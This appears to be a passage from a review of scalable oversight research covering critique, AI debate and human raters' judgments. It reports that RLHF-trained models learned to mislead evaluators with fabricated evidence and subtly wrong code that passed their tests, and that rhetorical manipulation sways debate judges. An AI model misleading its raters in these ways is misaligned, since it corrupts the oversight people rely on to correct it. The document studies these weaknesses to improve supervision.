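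Two other methods give the rater some help. With critique, an AI points out faults in another AI's work, and the rater reads the critique before deciding. This can spare her the search for faults, but she still has to judge whether the critique is right. With debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Their proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

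### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models using approval as the reward and had people evaluate answers from before and after training. The evaluators rated their confidence that each answer was right on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. In the reading task, they had three minutes to check an answer against a story too long to read in that time. Programmers had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

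| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, so the extra approvals can be divided between correct and wrong answers. If the share of correct answers stays the same while approval rises by x points and wrong verdicts rise by y, approvals of wrong answers rise by (x + y) ÷ 2 and approvals of correct answers by (x − y) ÷ 2, both as shares of all answers. In the first reading test, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of correct answers fell by about 5. In the other two tests, nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong answers. So the evaluators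 got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones (a lower d′) and didn't simply approve more of everything.

Rubber-stamping doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote while still being wrong. In the reading task, the trained models' answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer self-contradictions.

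Time pressure on the judges may not explain why the models learned to mislead people. The task-specific reward model learned from judges who had no time limit, yet training on their verdicts still made wrong answers more convincing to hurried evaluators. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

Critiques might help raters see through such answers, but there is little evidence that they do. Wen and colleagues note that in 2022 Saunders and colleagues tested their critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on helping evaluators includes no such test.

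### Two debaters or one adviser

A debater has a reason to expose an opponent's convincing mistake, but early tests were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a long story. Excerpts supporting each answer made the workers more accurate, but adding a written argument for each side did not improve their accuracy further.

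The same group then added rebuttals and allowed five minutes per judgment in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges who read arguments and rebuttals did no better than judges who saw only the excerpts.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate between humans with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with AI debaters. In both studies the judges could look through the story themselves, but debate did better when they couldn't and had to rely on the passages that debaters chose to quote.

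| | Time allowed | Verdict | Correct | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | One of two answers | 68–72%, depending on the type of question | 28–32% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 5 minutes | Seven-point scale, with a way to abstain | 72% | 21% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | Judge decides when to stop | Probability for each answer | 84% | 16% |
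| Michael and colleagues, one adviser | Judge decides when to stop | Probability for each answer | 74% | 26% (40% when the adviser was dishonest) |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | No limit | One of two answers, with confidence | 88% | 12% |
| Khan and colleagues, one adviser | No limit | One of two answers, with confidence | 78% | 22% |

The rows differ in too many ways to show that more time makes judges more accurate. For example, Khan's judges could trust quotations that software had checked against the story.

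Debate may help partly because it gives the judge a different kind of decision. With one adviser, she accepts or rejects a single case, and she can be too ready to accept. Michael's figures imply that judges rejected about 60% of the dishonest human advisers' answers and 12% of the honest ones' (d′ about 1.4, c about 0.5). In a debate she compares a true case with a false one, so a general readiness to accept no longer matters. Even if she judged each case no better than before, picking the stronger one would make her right about 84% of the time, which is what Michael and colleagues found. Hearing a second side could therefore explain the whole benefit, even if rebuttals added nothing. This is a rough calculation from 96 sessions with an adviser and 154 debates, but it fits Parrish's finding that rebuttals didn't help.

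Judges can also hurry themselves. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges lost a small part of their score for each extra round. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round, but that may not help much if judges who stop early are usually right.

### Debates without a hidden story

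The debaters in those experiments had read a story that the judge hadn't. An AI's advantage over its judge might instead be broader knowledge or better reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying the answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate. Among judges who had a single adviser instead, it fell from 51% to 49%. But the debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance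 in groups of around 100 people.

Rhetoric can also sway the judge of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a framing designed to stick in the judge's mind. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study included only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The human judges couldn't click straight through the debates, because each turn stayed on the screen for a minimum time.

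People who know little may be the easiest to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own answer, AI was as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Each person talked with only one AI, and a second AI arguing the other side might have helped. But scalable oversight is meant for questions on which judges have little reason to be confident.

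### When raters know what the AI thinks

Raters sometimes know, or can guess, which answer the AI prefers. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI that was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if the AI also suggested what to look up. Ten people who researched the questions without AI scored 73%.

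The freelancers also became more confident in the AI's answers during their research, including the wrong ones. Bonuses for accuracy didn't prevent this. Twenty minutes is far longer than any time limit in the previous table, so more time alone may not restore scrutiny once someone has seen the AI's answer.

In a second experiment, 192 people spent about seven minutes questioning a chatbot about each problem. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant.

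Recchia and colleagues told people only that the AI was usually right, not how confident it was in each answer. In the closest evidence on confidence, Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers were slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's probabilities. Raters might gain as much, but if they defer to high scores, the mistakes they are most likely to reward are the AI's confident ones. Training on their verdicts could then reinforce those mistakes, a risk that fact-checking doesn't carry.

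### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Suppose a rater compares two answers about a medicine. One recommends ten times the safe dose and the other a hundred times. She picks the first, and the record shows only her choice. It doesn't show that both answers could kill someone, how much worse the second one was, or whether she noticed the dose or just preferred the first answer's layout.

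Developers can recover part of this by collecting many comparisons. A common model gives each answer a score s and assumes that

chance that raters choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If 82% of raters choose answer A over answer B, the gap between their scores is 1.5. But scores of 9 and 7.5 fit that result as well as scores of −7.5 and −9, so comparisons alone can't show that both answers are bad. The gap also reflects how many raters noticed a difference, which is not the same as how much the difference matters. A spelling mistake that everyone sees could produce a bigger gap than a dangerous dose that most people miss.

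Grades help separate clear cases from close ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Before discussion, their preferences agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. It was an estimated 77% on the final 92 pairs of proposals, which also had to have scores at least two points apart. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs.

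Baig and colleagues could remove the near-ties only because the researchers did more than pick winners. With those pairs removed, the 77% figure is a poor guide to how often researchers agree on an ordinary pair, and agreement doesn't prove that the preferred proposal is better. The researchers may also have been short of time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

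Letting judges abstain may remove some of their guesses. In the debates with rebuttals, Parrish and colleagues first set the payments so that abstaining made sense for a judge less than 60% sure, then raised that threshold to 75%. Among judges who read the arguments, abstentions rose from 7% to 22%, wrong answers fell from 21% to 13%, and right answers fell from 72% to 65%. About half of the lost answers were therefore wrong, as you would expect if they were guesses. Leaving them out would do little harm to a training set. But the judges switched payment schemes partway through the study, so practice may explain part of the difference.

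Abstaining means "I can't tell", which is different from "both answers are wrong". A developer needs to know when both are wrong so that neither answer is rewarded. These debates always included one correct answer, so they can't show how well people would use a "neither" button.

### Nine judges and one misleading argument

Developers could ask several people to judge the same case. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least five are right is

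sum over k from 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k) ≈ 73%

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from nine. The majority is 13 points more accurate than any one of its members. But suppose one argument decides every judge's vote, and it is sound 60% of the time. All nine are then right together or wrong together, and the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single judge.

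A weaker shared influence can still make a majority much less accurate, because voting compounds whatever tendencies the judges share, including a susceptibility to jargon. In Liu's experiment, manipulative rhetoric for the wrong side lowered judges' accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points. A drop of that size would reduce individual accuracy from 60% to 51.4% and the majority's accuracy from 73% to about 53%.

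Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and counted votes after the debates. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time at that point. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by the judges' confidence 65.3%, gains of roughly one and four points over individual judges. Letting people discuss the case after the debate added nothing. The paper describes voting as producing the largest gains, but it measures those gains from before the debate.

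When a panel of AI judges was made up of copies of one model and most of them started with the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and going from three judges to seven didn't help. Different models may make different mistakes. When panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models discussed a case, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, although those judges also had different personas, which could explain part of the gain.

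### How far other experiments carry over

Studies of crowd workers are a better guide to how raters behave than studies of pilots or clinicians. Wen and colleagues note that developers often rely on untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on an evaluation. A pilot or surgeon has years of training in the task the AI is helping with and often soon sees whether the advice worked, while a rater may never find out.

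People can suspect an answer is wrong and still have nothing better to replace it with, and that finding probably does carry over. This problem limited the workers in Zhang and colleagues' census study, who followed the AI's confidence scores without becoming more accurate. A rater choosing between two bad answers about surgery is in the same position.

Evidence about automation bias applies less directly to debates and comparisons. In most approval experiments the screen shows one recommended answer, while a fair debate or comparison gives the judge no recommendation to defer to. Recchia's results suggest that the bias returns once raters know which answer the AI prefers. The rarity of faults should also matter less, because a judge who knows that one debater must be wrong has a reason to look for the mistake.

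The biggest difference is that a model trained on raters' approval changes in response to their verdicts, while an icing aid stays the same whichever warnings pilots believe. This training can remove the mistakes that raters notice and leave those they miss, so error rates from a fixed set of planted faults may look too good a few months later.

Unlike a debate, an approval prompt also has no opponent. A company could have a second AI argue against each command, but the programmer would have to read its arguments. Michael's sessions averaged about 1,000 words, or roughly four minutes of reading. At that length, the programmer would read for 40 minutes a day to cover the ten high-risk actions in the previous section's design, and for more than 13 hours to cover all 200 prompts.

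### Which effects researchers have tested

| Feature | Varied in these studies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Only in a pilot by Parrish and colleagues (60, 90 or 120 seconds) | Almost no difference |
| One adviser or two debaters | Yes | Debate clearly better in two studies, uncertain in a third |
| Reward for abstaining | Yes | Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones |
| Yes-or-no or graded verdict on the same answers | No | – |
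| A "both are bad" option | No | – |
| Debate with and without a deadline | No | – |

The claim that hurry makes raters worse judges of advanced AI therefore rests mainly on experiments with other tasks. Parrish's pilot is weak evidence against it. In the main study, which had a 90-second limit, half of the workers who saw the arguments finished within 57 seconds, so most probably didn't need more time. They may also have been too unfamiliar with the stories for another half-minute to help.

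Wen's reading task would be a better test of how time limits affect judgment, because its evaluators used all of their three minutes. Researchers could give one group three minutes and another thirty to judge the same answers. If the second group approved far fewer wrong answers and no fewer correct ones, developers could improve their training data by paying evaluators for more time. If it approved just as many wrong answers, developers would instead need to give evaluators better evidence or an opponent who challenges the answers.
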